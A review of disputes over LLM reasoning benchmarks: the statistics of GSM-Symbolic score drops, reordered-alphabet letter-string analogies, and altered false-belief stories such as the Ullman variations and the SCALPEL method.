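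Some of the largest changes in score may be mistakes in the table of results. For five base models, the table gives the same score on the variants as for their instruction-trained versions. Both versions of Gemma 7B have 25.6%, for example. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the models again. The base Gemma 7B scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, and its instruction-trained version scored 22.8% on the variants. Llama 3 8B lost 7.6 points in the new run, where the earlier results had shown an odd gain of 13.6.

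The original table may repeat the instruction-trained models' scores in the base models' rows. Długosz and colleagues suspect later changes to the model files and small differences in the prompts, which could explain other mismatches.

### How far a score on 100 problems moves by chance

A score on 100 problems is an estimate, and its typical error is:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the model's true accuracy and *n* is the number of problems. For a model that solves 90% of problems of this kind, √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points. This model would score 93% or more on about one in five random sets of 100 problems. If it then scored its true 90% on the variants, its score would drop by at least 3 points even though the new numbers made no difference.

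In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post for the machine-learning conference ICLR, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) treated every question as an independent trial and found a statistically significant change for only four of the 25 models. Phi-2, Gemma 7B and an early Mistral model did worse on the variants, and Llama 3 8B did better. The results for Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B depend on the rows of the original table that look wrong.

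They also dispute the importance of a second finding. Mirzadeh and colleagues divided the variants into 50 sets of 100, one variant per template, and thought it striking that a model's accuracy differed between sets. For Gemma 2 9B, the gap between the best and worst set was more than 12 points. But an accuracy of 79% on 100 independent questions has a standard error of about 4 points, and the best and worst of 50 such scores would typically be about 18 points apart. The actual gap is smaller, probably because the model solves some of the problems in nearly every version and others in almost none.

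In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that someone who understood a problem would solve it whatever names it used, and someone who didn't would always fail. A pupil who can do ten primary-school problems but not ten secondary-school ones scores 10 out of 20 every time, so it would be misleading to say the pupil has a 50% chance on each question. This is a fair objection to treating every question alike, but it applies less well when the numbers change, because even someone who understands the problem can make a mistake adding them up.

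Mirzadeh and colleagues' significance test overstates the evidence for a decline because it compares the 50 scores on the variants with the original score as if the original score were exact. The average of 50 scores with a standard deviation of 3 points has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so even a 1-point drop looks significant. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that the declines would not be significant under Ivanova and colleagues' assumptions.

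### Why 5,000 variants are not 5,000 independent questions

Fifty variants of the toy problem share one story and one solution method. A model that misunderstands the story will probably get most of them wrong, so the fiftieth variant adds little information beyond the first few. In Długosz and colleagues' run, the largest model, Gemma 2 27B, got every version right or every version wrong for 56 of the 100 problems. An analysis that treats the 5,000 results as independent will therefore understate the uncertainty.

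Długosz and colleagues handled this with a *mixed-effects model*, a statistical method for data that come in groups. In simplified form:

log-odds of a correct answer = overall level + level of this problem + effect of being a variant

The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. The middle term, a random intercept, is a separate difficulty level for each template, shared by the original and its 50 variants. The last term is the quantity of interest, which shows whether a model does worse on variants than on the originals of the same problems. This comparison also makes the test more sensitive, because it removes the large differences in difficulty between problems.

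To see how much the result depended on the particular 100 problems, Długosz and colleagues resampled the templates. They drew 100 templates at random with replacement, so some appeared more than once and others not at all. Each drawn template included its original problem and all its variants. They then fitted the statistical model to the new sample and repeated the process 2,000 times. They counted the effect as significant at the 5% level if fewer than 2.5% of the usable results pointed in the opposite direction from the rest.

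By this standard, 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. However, with 20 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance even if changing the numbers had no effect. After a correction for this, only Phi-2's decline, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant.

The count clearly depends on the analysis:

| Analysis | Models that did significantly worse |
|---|---|
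| Mirzadeh and colleagues: original score treated as exact | The great majority |
| Ivanova and colleagues: every question treated as independent | 3 of 25 |
| Długosz and colleagues: problem difficulty included, templates resampled | 8 of 20 |
| The same, corrected for 20 tests | 1 of 20 |

Długosz and colleagues first fitted each model once, without resampling, and found ten significant declines. One of the two extra cases came from a fit that had not worked properly.

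### Larger numbers in the variants

The template for the toy problem draws the total number of toys from between 100 and 500, so it could never produce the original problem, where the total is 62. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this and estimated how much the template's numbers would lower the accuracy of two small models, based on how often each got plain additions wrong. Phi-3.5 mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. For the instruction-trained Llama 3 8B, the estimates were 98.2% and 99.0%.

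Długosz and colleagues found that larger numbers were common across the whole set. At the size where the two distributions differ most, the share of numbers no larger than that is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. To measure the effect on accuracy, they gave each question a number load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its whole numbers written in digits, so multiplying any one of them by ten adds 1.

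The next table compares the original toy problem with one of its variants:

| | Original | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the text | 31, 8, 9, 62 | 71, 47, 30, 238 |
| Their logarithms | 1.49, 0.90, 0.95, 1.79 | 1.85, 1.67, 1.48, 2.38 |
| Number load | 5.1 | 7.4 |
| Answer | 14 | 90 |

For Phi-3.5 mini, each extra unit of load multiplied the odds of a correct answer by 0.74. The difference between these two versions would roughly halve the odds, lowering a 90% chance of success to about 82%.

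Mistral 7B Instruct's attempt at this variant shows that one answer can contain different kinds of error. The model added 71, 47 and 30 and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and output a statement that the problem contained an error. The wrong sum is an arithmetic mistake, but the subtraction suggests that the model had lost track of what it was calculating.

Mirzadeh and colleagues knew that the variants had more three-digit answers. They had widened the ranges slightly to get enough valid variants, and argued that modern models could handle numbers of this size. As evidence, they reported that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma 2 9B's solutions were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference grows over several steps. If each problem took four independent calculations, the chance of getting them all right would be 95.7% on GSM8K and 93.4%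 on the variants.

Gemma 2 9B was also a poor model to generalise from, because its base version showed no effect of number load in Długosz and colleagues' analysis, whereas four of the other seven models with significant declines showed one.

Both sides agree that the test is supposed to measure reasoning, not arithmetic, so larger numbers breach isolation. To estimate how much of the decline larger numbers explain, Długosz and colleagues added number load to their statistical model and re-estimated the effect of being a variant. The next table gives the results as odds ratios, the odds of solving a variant divided by the odds of solving the original. A ratio of 1 means no difference. With a ratio of 0.33, a language model that has a 90% chance of solving an original would have about a 75% chance of solving a variant.

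| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for number load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| Phi-3.5 mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
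| Gemma 7B, instruction-trained | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

Four of the eight declines were no longer significant after allowing for number load, and Długosz and colleagues describe number size as accounting for them. The odds ratios support a weaker claim. Measured in log-odds, the adjustment removed about half of the effect for Phi-3.5 mini and 40% for Mistral, but only about a fifth for the two Gemma models that lost significance. Gemma 2B's decline had been only modestly significant, so a small change in its odds ratio, from 0.42 to 0.49, was enough to make it non-significant.

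Number load is also a rough measure. It leaves out fractions, decimals and numbers written as words, and it doesn't account for whether a sum involves carrying. Harder arithmetic could therefore still explain some of the remaining effect. A more direct test would give each variant numbers of about the same size as the original's.

### Four other ways of asking

Długosz and colleagues then gave the eight models four new prompts. Each had the same eight worked examples as before but wrote out the solutions differently:

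- plain sentences in new wording
- sentences under the headings "Given", "To find" and "Solution"
- a short Python function, which a computer then runs
- a Python function with the same three-part structure

For five of the eight models, the decline was no longer significant with any of the new prompts. It remained significant for Phi-2 with both sentence prompts, for Gemma 2B with the plain sentences, and, barely, for Phi-3.5 mini with the short Python function.

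The Python prompts separate arithmetic from the rest of the task, because the model only has to set up the calculation. Phi-2 benefited most. With the short function, it solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, which eliminated its 20-point decline. Długosz and colleagues conclude that Phi-2 could work out what to do but made mistakes with larger numbers. Their number-load analysis fits this conclusion less well, since most of Phi-2's decline remained after they allowed for number size. Either the measure misses part of what makes arithmetic hard for Phi-2, or writing code helped it in some other way.

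They offer different diagnoses for other models, some on thin evidence. Gemma 2B's decline vanished when the prompt made it list the given quantities first, which they take as a sign that the model normally fails to match each number to what it describes. But the decline vanished mostly because the model solved fewer originals, 12 instead of the 19 it solved with the first prompt. Its accuracy on the variants rose only from 12.0% to 14.5%.

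Llama 3 8B's results with the two sentence prompts are even harder to interpret. It solved only 21% and 16% of the original problems and often gave no answer. Długosz and colleagues suggest that following an unfamiliar format while solving the problem was too difficult for it. A model that fails most questions because of their format can't show much sensitivity to their numbers.

They think Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral relied on patterns from their training data, because the models' scores fell only with the original prompt and number size did not explain the declines. But with the structured sentences, Gemma's score rose from 69% to 72% on the originals and from 61.1% to 71.2% on the variants, so the new format seems to have fixed whatever had lowered its score on the variants. If remembering the originals had helped Gemma, one might have expected a new prompt to disrupt that memory and lower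 its score on them.

Changing the prompt can affect a model's accuracy more than changing the numbers. GPT-4o mini solved 95% of the 100 original problems when Mirzadeh and colleagues showed it eight worked examples, and 89% when Golsefid showed it none. The reported drop from changing the names and numbers was smaller, at 3.3 points.

### What a non-significant decline leaves open

Only 8 of 20 models declined significantly, but the other 12 may also have been affected. The instruction-trained Llama 3 8B's drop of 7.1 points was not significant, even though it was larger than Mathstral's significant drop of 6.9 points. For Gemma 2 27B, the plausible range for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, which is compatible with a severe decline, no change or an improvement.

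Adding more variants of each question would barely help, because the main source of uncertainty is that there are only 100 originals. If a model solves 90% of the originals, a tester would need roughly 800 originals to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point drop, by the simple formula for independent questions. Pairing each original with its variants would reduce this number. GSM8K has enough test questions for a larger study, but someone would have to write the templates.

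In Długosz and colleagues' run, 19 of the 20 models did worse on the variants, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. If each model were independently as likely to improve as to decline, 19 or more would decline about twice in 100,000 runs. But nine of the 20 are Gemma models and five come from Mistral, and related models tend to make similar mistakes. Ivanova and colleagues tried to correct for this by taking one model from each of seven groups. The overall decline was barely significant when they used the largest model from each group (p = 0.047) and not significant when they used the smallest (p = 0.078).

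The models all answered the same questions, so choosing unrelated models doesn't rule out a problem with the questions themselves. If the original numbers happen to be easier, all the models will tend to score lower on the variants, including those that have never seen GSM8K. Because the declines are consistent, random error in individual models' scores is unlikely to explain the whole effect. But the models may have memorised the originals or the variants may be harder, and testing more than twenty models on the same questions wouldn't show which explanation is right.

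It would be more useful to check for recalled answers, by counting how often models answer 14 to a new version of the toy problem.

### Results for newer models

Długosz and colleagues tested only older models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They left out the original study's four OpenAI models because of cost and practicality. Their results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026, which make far fewer mistakes on problems like these.

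The closest comparison is *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026), which tested Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, on 1,000 GSM-Symbolic problems paired with their originals. When the model reasoned in words, its accuracy fell by 1.3 percentage points, and 1.8% of the problems "broke" under the changes. If that means 18 problems went from right to wrong, about five must have gone from wrong to right. GSM-Symbolic has only 100 templates, so a few awkward ones could account for most of the 18.

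Letting Haiku write and run Python code did not make it more robust. Reasoning in words had the smallest drop, though the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. Unlike Phi-2, Haiku evidently had little to gain from using code for the arithmetic.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*, the replication that audited the added clauses, also tested GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 on 1,000 variants from the main set. It describes the benchmark as saturated, meaning these models' scores are too high to distinguish between them. It calculates margins of error by resampling the 100 templates, as Długosz and colleagues do.

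*Testing LLM Arithmetic Reasoning Generalization with Automatic Numeric-Remapping Attacks* (2026) automatically changes the numbers in several sets of word problems and reports that models with good scores on the originals can do substantially worse on the new versions. According to *Same Quantity, Different Answer* (2026), the reference answers for the new versions come from programs that a language model inferred from the problems, and the numerical precision is unspecified. If the new numbers don't divide evenly, the program might give 7.67 buses where a sensible reader would answer 8. Someone would need to solve a sample of the new problems by hand before attributing the lower scores to the models.

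## Reordered alphabets: a test of analogy or of counting?

In a letter-string analogy, the solver sees how one string of letters changes and must change another string in the same way. If a b c d becomes a b c e, most people change i j k l to i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next letter of the alphabet. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter devised these puzzles in the 1980s and various websites discuss them, so a language model's training data may include many of them.

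A tester can make a less familiar version by reordering the alphabet. One such order, written without spaces, is xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse.

In this alphabet n comes after t, so the same rule changes b f z t to b f z n. It should also change p d i c to p d i s, because s comes after c. A model that reverted to the ordinary alphabet would answer p d i d.

Models from 2022 to 2024 often failed problems that used a reordered alphabet. Researchers disagree about whether the models missed the analogy or miscounted letter positions. If they miscounted, the reordering breaches isolation, much as the larger numbers in GSM-Symbolic do.

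### GPT-3 against 57 students

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, compared GPT-3 with 57 undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. Their letter-string problems used six kinds of change:

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | a b c d → a b c d e |
| Replace the last letter with its successor | a b c d → a b c e |
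| Replace the first letter with its predecessor | b c d e → a c d e |
| Remove a repeated letter | a b b c d → a b c d |
| Fix the sequence | a b c w e → a b c d e |
| Sort the letters | a d c b e → a b c d e |

Some problems are harder because they include up to three *generalisations*, which are differences between the example and the string to be changed. Doubling every letter is one generalisation, so if a b c d becomes a b c e, then i i j j k k l l should become i i j j k k m m.

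GPT-3's odds of answering correctly were 1.76 times the students', mainly because it did better on problems with no generalisations. GPT-3 and the students tended to do worse on the same kinds of problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had acquired an ability to solve analogies without direct training on them.

They also invented *digit matrices*, three-by-three grids of digits with one missing entry that the solver must work out. GPT-3 outscored 40 students on these too. De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025) confirmed the digit-matrix results with the open model Mixtral 8x7B in their replication, *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*.

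### A new alphabet and a longer interval

Hodel and West (2024) object in *Response* that GPT-3 may have seen similar problems in training. They tested GPT-3 and 121 University of Washington students on problems with an interval of two letters instead of one, first in the ordinary alphabet and then in the reordered one above. In the reordered alphabet, x y l k becomes x y l b, skipping w, so t n j r should become t n j a.

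The students did about as well on these variants as on the original problems. With both the new alphabet and the longer interval, GPT-3 solved fewer than 10% of the problems in four of the six categories. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, perhaps because both use only letters already in the string.

When both the alphabet and the interval change, a model might fail because of either one. Hodel and West tested GPT-3 on the new alphabet with the ordinary interval, but only to check that it could handle such an alphabet at all. They required accuracy of at least 30% of its original level, which GPT-3 reached for every kind of transformation except the predecessor. By that standard, a model could lose two-thirds of its accuracy from the new alphabet alone and still pass.

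### Twenty-eight alphabets and 263 people

Lewis and Mitchell varied the alphabet more systematically. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, with seven different alphabets for each number, and also made alphabets out of non-letter symbols. They recruited 263 people, who solved 14 problems each, and tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same kinds of problem. The next table shows accuracy by the number of generalisations, averaged over all the alphabets, including the ordinary one:

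| | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 75.4% | 35.8% | 31.7% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3 | 48.8% | 33.3% | 19.4% | 16.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 35.0% | 17.5% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-4 | 45.2% | 27.1% | 21.9% | 19.5% |

On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse with reordered letters and worse still with symbols. On the hardest problems, people and models both did badly with every alphabet, so those results are weak evidence about the effect of reordering.

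The near tie between people and GPT-3 on problems with one generalisation is misleading because only the human average includes problems with symbols. People's accuracy dropped substantially on those problems, and GPT-3 was no longer available when the researchers ran them.

Some of the wrong answers followed a reasonable rule that the testers hadn't intended. If a b c d becomes a b c e, a solver might conclude that the last letter always becomes e and answer i j k e. In samples of errors on the simplest problems, Lewis and Mitchell found that 39% of people's errors followed such a rule, compared with 22% of GPT-4's and 6% of GPT-3's. Counting these answers as correct would raise people's accuracy to roughly 85%, GPT-4's to 57% and GPT-3's to 52%, so ambiguity doesn't explain the gap between people and the models.

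The models also made mistakes that very few people made, such as using the ordinary alphabet instead of the one in the question. This error suggests recall, though the samples do not show how common it was.

To check that the models understood the new alphabets, Lewis and Mitchell borrowed the idea of a *comprehension check* from *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023). They showed a model the alphabet and asked which letter came immediately after or before a given letter. Where the reordering had affected the pair of letters, GPT-4 named the next letter correctly every time and the preceding one 97% of the time. GPT-3 got 82% of the next letters right.

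GPT-3.5 correctly named the next letter 95% of the time but the preceding letter only 75% of the time. Lewis and Mitchell's earlier paper, *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (2024), shows that the model did worst when only two letters had moved, naming the preceding letter correctly just 49% of the time. The model may have fallen back on the ordinary alphabet when the new one looked almost the same.

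### Digit matrices with symbols

Unfamiliar symbols did not always cause large drops in accuracy. When Lewis and Mitchell replaced the digits in the digit matrices with symbols, accuracy fell only slightly, from 71.5% to 70.4% for people, from 81.3% to 79.0% for GPT-3.5 and from 81.0% to 79.2% for GPT-4.

However, the symbol version of the matrices left out the problems in which digits increase or decrease across the grid, because symbols have no natural order. Webb and colleagues had found those problems harder than the others, so leaving them out may have hidden a small decline in scores. They are also the matrices that depend on knowing what comes next in a sequence. The stable scores therefore fit the idea that the models could handle new symbols but had trouble with a new order.

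The effect of another change to the matrices is harder to explain by counting, because the change adds none. Moving the blank from the bottom-right corner to a random position lowered GPT-4's accuracy to 47.7% and GPT-3.5's to 48.0%, while people scored 77.1%. GPT-4 could point out the blank in all nine positions. But when the blank comes last, the answer is the natural continuation of the text, which suits a program trained to predict the next word. Moving it removes that help, so this failure could come from the format as well as from weak reasoning.

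### GPT-4 with and without code

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) argue in their reply, *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, that a solver must convert the letters of a reordered alphabet into positions, and that language models are bad at the counting this requires. Counting would then be an auxiliary task demand.

They used the reordered alphabet from Hodel and West's study. Ninety-nine people solved problems with an interval of one, and another 97 solved problems with an interval of two. On its own, GPT-4 did much worse than people, but it did about as well as they did when it could write and run Python code. It used the code to look up each letter's position. For example, it found that q a h v had changed to q a h m because the last letter had moved forward two places, and it correctly changed k w b f to k w b t.

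The two conditions differed in more than the code. Without code, GPT-4 answered 300 problems at each interval, with instructions to give only the answer. With code, it answered 60 problems at each interval, had a different prompt and could reason in writing. Its word choice was also more random (a temperature of 1 instead of 0), and the researchers asked again whenever it declined to answer. The improvement could have come from any of these changes.

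The published version, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), adds controls that answer much of this objection. Written reasoning without code improved GPT-4's accuracy, but left it well below both people and GPT-4 with code. When told not to run any code, the code version solved 22.5% of the problems, almost the same as ordinary GPT-4's 21.7%. GPT-4 was also asked to name the interval between two letters in a reordered alphabet. The true intervals ranged from −2 to 2, and GPT-4 was right only 10.8% of the time.

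GPT-4's training data might have included the problems, since they were online before its cutoff date. The 2024 version addresses this by adding a second reordered alphabet, and GPT-4 with code did about as well on it.

Besides counting, code turns the letters into numbers (t and n become 9 and 10), and a model's training data contains far more patterns in numbers than in shuffled letters. Webb and colleagues accept that the code made the problems more familiar, but point out that people also solve problems by putting them in a familiar form, and that GPT-4 did so without being told to. A tester could separate the two effects by giving the model a list showing the letters one and two places after each letter. That would remove the counting without introducing numbers.

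The error counts in the 2024 version show which problems code helped with. There were ten problems of each kind at each interval:

| Change | Correct, interval of one | Correct, interval of two | Errors that followed a valid alternative rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the sequence | 10 | 1 | 0 of 9 |
| Successor | 10 | 9 | 0 of 1 |
| Predecessor | 8 | 8 | 0 of 4 |
| Remove a repeated letter | 9 | 9 | 1 of 2 |
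| Fix the sequence | 0 | 0 | 16 of 20 |
| Sort the letters | 3 | 3 | 6 of 14 |

GPT-4 solved 70 of the 120 problems, or 58%, with a margin of error of about 9 points. Its accuracy could therefore be the same as that of humans, or moderately higher or lower.

The results for extending a sequence support the counting explanation. In the nine failures at an interval of two, GPT-4 assumed the interval was one without using code to measure it. It used code in its only success.

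Counting cannot have been the only obstacle, because GPT-4 solved none of the 20 problems that required fixing a sequence. Most of its wrong answers to those problems followed an alternative rule, as did some of its wrong answers to sorting problems. In one sorting problem, x k l y w becomes x y l k w, and the solver must change h r q a j in the same way. The expected answer is j r q a h, which puts the letters in the order of the new alphabet. But the example also fits the rule "swap the second and fourth letters", which gives h a q r j. A tester who wants to know whether the model can reason by analogy should arguably accept both answers.

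### Naming the next letter and recognising an interval

Lewis and Mitchell reject the counting explanation. They say that to change p d i c, a solver needs to know only what "successor" means in the new alphabet, not that c is the 24th letter. They add that Hofstadter meant these puzzles to test analogy without arithmetic.

They are right that a person can find c in the list and read off the letter after it. Their simplest problems use neighbouring letters, so trouble with an interval of two cannot explain why the models failed those. But their comprehension checks do not show that a model could handle the interval of two in Hodel and West's problems, because a model could answer every next-letter question by copying whatever follows the given letter in the list, without being able to skip a letter.

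Even with an interval of one, the check tests only the second of the two steps the analogy requires. The solver must first recognise from the example that n is the letter after t, and then find the letter after c. GPT-4 could name the next letter almost perfectly, but its poor results at naming intervals suggest that it had trouble with the first step.

The two sides also disagree about what counts as analogy. Lewis and Mitchell treat recognising a successor in an unfamiliar order as part of the ability they are testing. Webb and colleagues treat it as a step that supplies the input to analogical reasoning, so a solver can be bad at it and still reason well about the relations once it has them. More accuracy scores won't settle this disagreement, but testers can measure the two steps separately.

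Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, did test intervals longer than one place. They gave simple letter-string problems to 42 children aged seven to nine, 62 adults and four models, using the ordinary alphabet, the Greek alphabet and a list of symbols. They also asked the models which letter came one or two places before or after a given one. All four models did worse at two places than at one, which may explain why they struggled with the only analogy that used an interval of two.

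Claude 3.5 named letters about equally well in all three alphabets, yet its accuracy on the analogies fell from 68% with the ordinary alphabet to 62% with the Greek one and 46% with symbols. Difficulty naming letters therefore doesn't fully explain the drop. The models could use at most ten tokens (words or parts of words) per answer, so they had no room to reason in writing.

The symbol results are more uncertain because the symbol list printed in the paper does not match its answer key. The list has a question mark between "{" and "=", but two of the five keyed answers are correct only if "=" comes directly after "{", and a third uses a bracket that is not on the list. This is probably a misprint, since adults gave the keyed answer 89% of the time. But if the models received the printed list, some of their answers that were marked wrong were correct.

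### Five models from 2026

Long, Xu and Parhi (2026), in *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models*, gave Webb and colleagues' problems to five newer models. Each model solved 600 problems at each interval:

| Model | Interval of one | Interval of two | Weakest category at an interval of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 99.2% | 97.3% | Extend the sequence, 93% |
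| Kimi-K3 | 90.5% | 85.3% | Fix the sequence, 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 80.7% | 76.0% | Sort the letters, 30% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 64.3% | 62.7% | Fix the sequence, 3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.7% | 29.5% | Fix the sequence, 7% |

Long and colleagues do not report giving the models any way to run code. If the models had none, GPT-5.4's results show that a language model can now do the necessary counting itself, at least when it can reason before answering. At low reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 solved 89.3% of the problems with an interval of one.

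The scores are weaker evidence that GPT-5.4 could handle any reordered alphabet. The study used only one, and problems of this kind had been public for at least two years, so the newer models may have been trained on them. A tester could easily rule this out by generating a new alphabet for every problem.

GLM-5.3 lost half its accuracy when the interval increased to two, as one would expect of a model that has trouble counting. The longer interval made little difference to Qwen3.8-27B's overall score, but that model solved only 3% of the problems that required fixing a sequence, compared with about 75% of the rest. Like GPT-4 with code, it may have been following another valid rule. Long and colleagues marked every answer other than the expected one as wrong and did not examine the errors, so we cannot tell from their scores how often this happened.

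### What human accuracy validates

High human accuracy on a variant is good evidence of answer validity because it shows that people can understand the instructions and usually arrive at the expected answer. Hodel and West use their students' scores to confirm that their problems are sound. They do not treat the gap between people and GPT-3 as in itself evidence about reasoning. They argue that, by that logic, children could not reason about new problems because adults do better.

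In Stevenson and colleagues' study, GPT-4o scored 85% with the ordinary alphabet and 48% with symbols, while children scored 62% and 67%. The children's steady accuracy across alphabets is more informative than how they compared with GPT-4o, because it shows that the new alphabets did not make the problems harder for them.

Human accuracy cannot show that a variant meets the isolation condition for a model. Someone looking at a printed alphabet can find the letter two places along with little effort, so people's scores will stay high even if the variant adds a step that is very hard for a model. To detect such a step, the tester has to give the model that step alone, as Webb and colleagues did with intervals.

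Human scores also depend on who takes the test and how. Webb and colleagues' students did worse than GPT-3 on the simplest problems in the ordinary alphabet, while the people Lewis and Mitchell recruited generally did better than the models. With a reordered alphabet and an interval of two, Hodel and West's students did about as well as they did on the original problems, but the 97 people in Webb and colleagues' later study averaged 51.5%. Hodel and West's students saw an extra example that introduced the new alphabet, and they also solved problems in the ordinary one, which may have helped.

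Long and colleagues use that 51.5% as their human baseline, and GLM-5.3 was the only model to score below it at an interval of two. But nearly half of people's answers differ from the key, so the average is hard to interpret without seeing the individual answers. The key is doubtful if most of the differing answers agree with each other, but if they are scattered, the problems were probably just hard.

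## Altered false-belief stories: which inference fails?

Stories about what a character believes raise the same problem as reordered alphabets, because an edit may add a step that people take without noticing. Many of the disputed stories are based on the *unexpected-contents task*, which developmental psychologists devised in the 1980s. A child learns that a crayon box holds sweets, and must say what someone who has not looked inside will think it holds. The right answer is crayons, which is a *false belief* because the box holds sweets.

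In 2023, Michal Kosinski of Stanford University adapted the false-belief task into short texts for language models. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but its label says "chocolate". Sam has never seen the bag and cannot see inside it, and she reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a 99% probability to "chocolate" as the end of a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. When the sentence said that she opened the bag and looked inside, the model switched to "popcorn". Kosinski concluded that such models could solve these tasks about as well as nine-year-olds.

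### Ullman's eight changes

Ullman made the bag out of transparent plastic, so Sam could see the popcorn. He also made three other changes to her story and four to a story in which John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box while John is away.

The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 assigned to the answer that was correct in the original story. The first column of figures is for a sentence about what the character believes. The second is for a sentence about where the character will look for the cat or, in Sam's story, what she loves eating, given that she is delighted to find the bag.

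| Change to the story | Belief | Food or search |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam about the popcorn, and she believes it | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is *on* the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
| Mark phones John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
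| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

GPT-3.5 could have got the original bag story right by always answering with the word on the label. With the transparent bag, this shortcut gives the wrong answer, because Sam can see that the label is wrong.

But the model favoured "popcorn" when the sentence was about what Sam loves eating. Ullman had initially reported a failure there too, because an accidental extra space in his prompt made "chocolate" the more likely word. A result from one story with one wording is therefore weak evidence.

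Some of the other changes also cause problems. If Sam can neither read the label nor see into the bag, she has no reason to believe it contains popcorn, so neither word is a correct ending. That story needs an answer like "she doesn't know". In the story where Sam fills the bag with popcorn and labels it "chocolate", it is unclear why she would do this, and the story needs to give a reason.

### More stories, same result

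In *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2024) applied Ullman's changes to many of Kosinski's stories. One researcher wrote each altered story and another checked it. *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each got only 18.8% of the unexpected-contents questions with transparent containers right. These were models from 2023, so the figure is now of historical interest.

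With two possible answers, guessing would give about 50%, so a score of 18.8% means that something led the models to favour the label. Because the old answer is the only possible wrong answer here, repeating it is weaker evidence of recall than it would be in an arithmetic problem.

Shapira and colleagues also wrote stories in which the label was correct, and nearly all the recent models did well on them. A model that always repeats the label would also do well, so these results do not rule out that shortcut.

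They conclude that the models relied on shallow rules, but also suggest two reasons why a model might favour the label. People seldom write down the obvious, so a model trained on their text may assign a higher probability to a surprising story than to one in which a character sees popcorn and believes it is popcorn. Models trained to be helpful may also treat every detail as relevant, including the label.

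### One added inference at a time

Pi and colleagues tried to find which inference the models failed to make. Their method, SCALPEL, adds one missing step to the story and checks whether accuracy recovers.

In one of their stories, a container in a freezer is full of ice cream, but its label says "jam". Anna has never seen it before. She reads the label and is delighted to have found the container, and the model must say whether she loves eating ice cream or jam. If the container is opaque, the answer is jam. If it is transparent, the expected answer is ice cream, but reaching it takes several steps:

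1. People can see into a transparent container.
2. Anna looks at the container when she reads its label.
3. She recognises the ice cream.
4. She trusts what she sees over the label.
5. She is delighted because she loves what she has found.

The researchers used 14 such stories and collected 20 answers from each model to each version of each story, or 280 answers per version. They let the answers vary randomly to estimate how often each error occurred, and swapped the contents and the label to balance out any link between a food and a container.

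| Version of the transparent story | Explanation under test | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further change | | 22% | 20% |
| "See-through" replaces "transparent" | The model misses the meaning of "transparent" | 19% | 20% |
| Anyone can see inside the container | The same, spelled out further | 19% | 20% |
| Anna reads the label, then looks at the container | The model does not infer that she looks at it | 37% | 40% |
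| Anna looks carefully at the container, then reads the label | Looking helps only if it comes last | 33% | 36% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what is inside | The model does not infer that she recognises the contents | 54% | 90% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and recognises what it says | Any sentence of this length would help | Not tested | 27% |
| Anna reads the label, looks, and visualises what is inside | Any mention of her thoughts would help | Not tested | 56% |

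Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference. Saying that Anna looks at the container doubled GPT-4's accuracy to 40%, though the model still chose the label more often than not. The gain was about the same whether she looked before or after reading the label, so it did not depend on the story mentioning the contents last.

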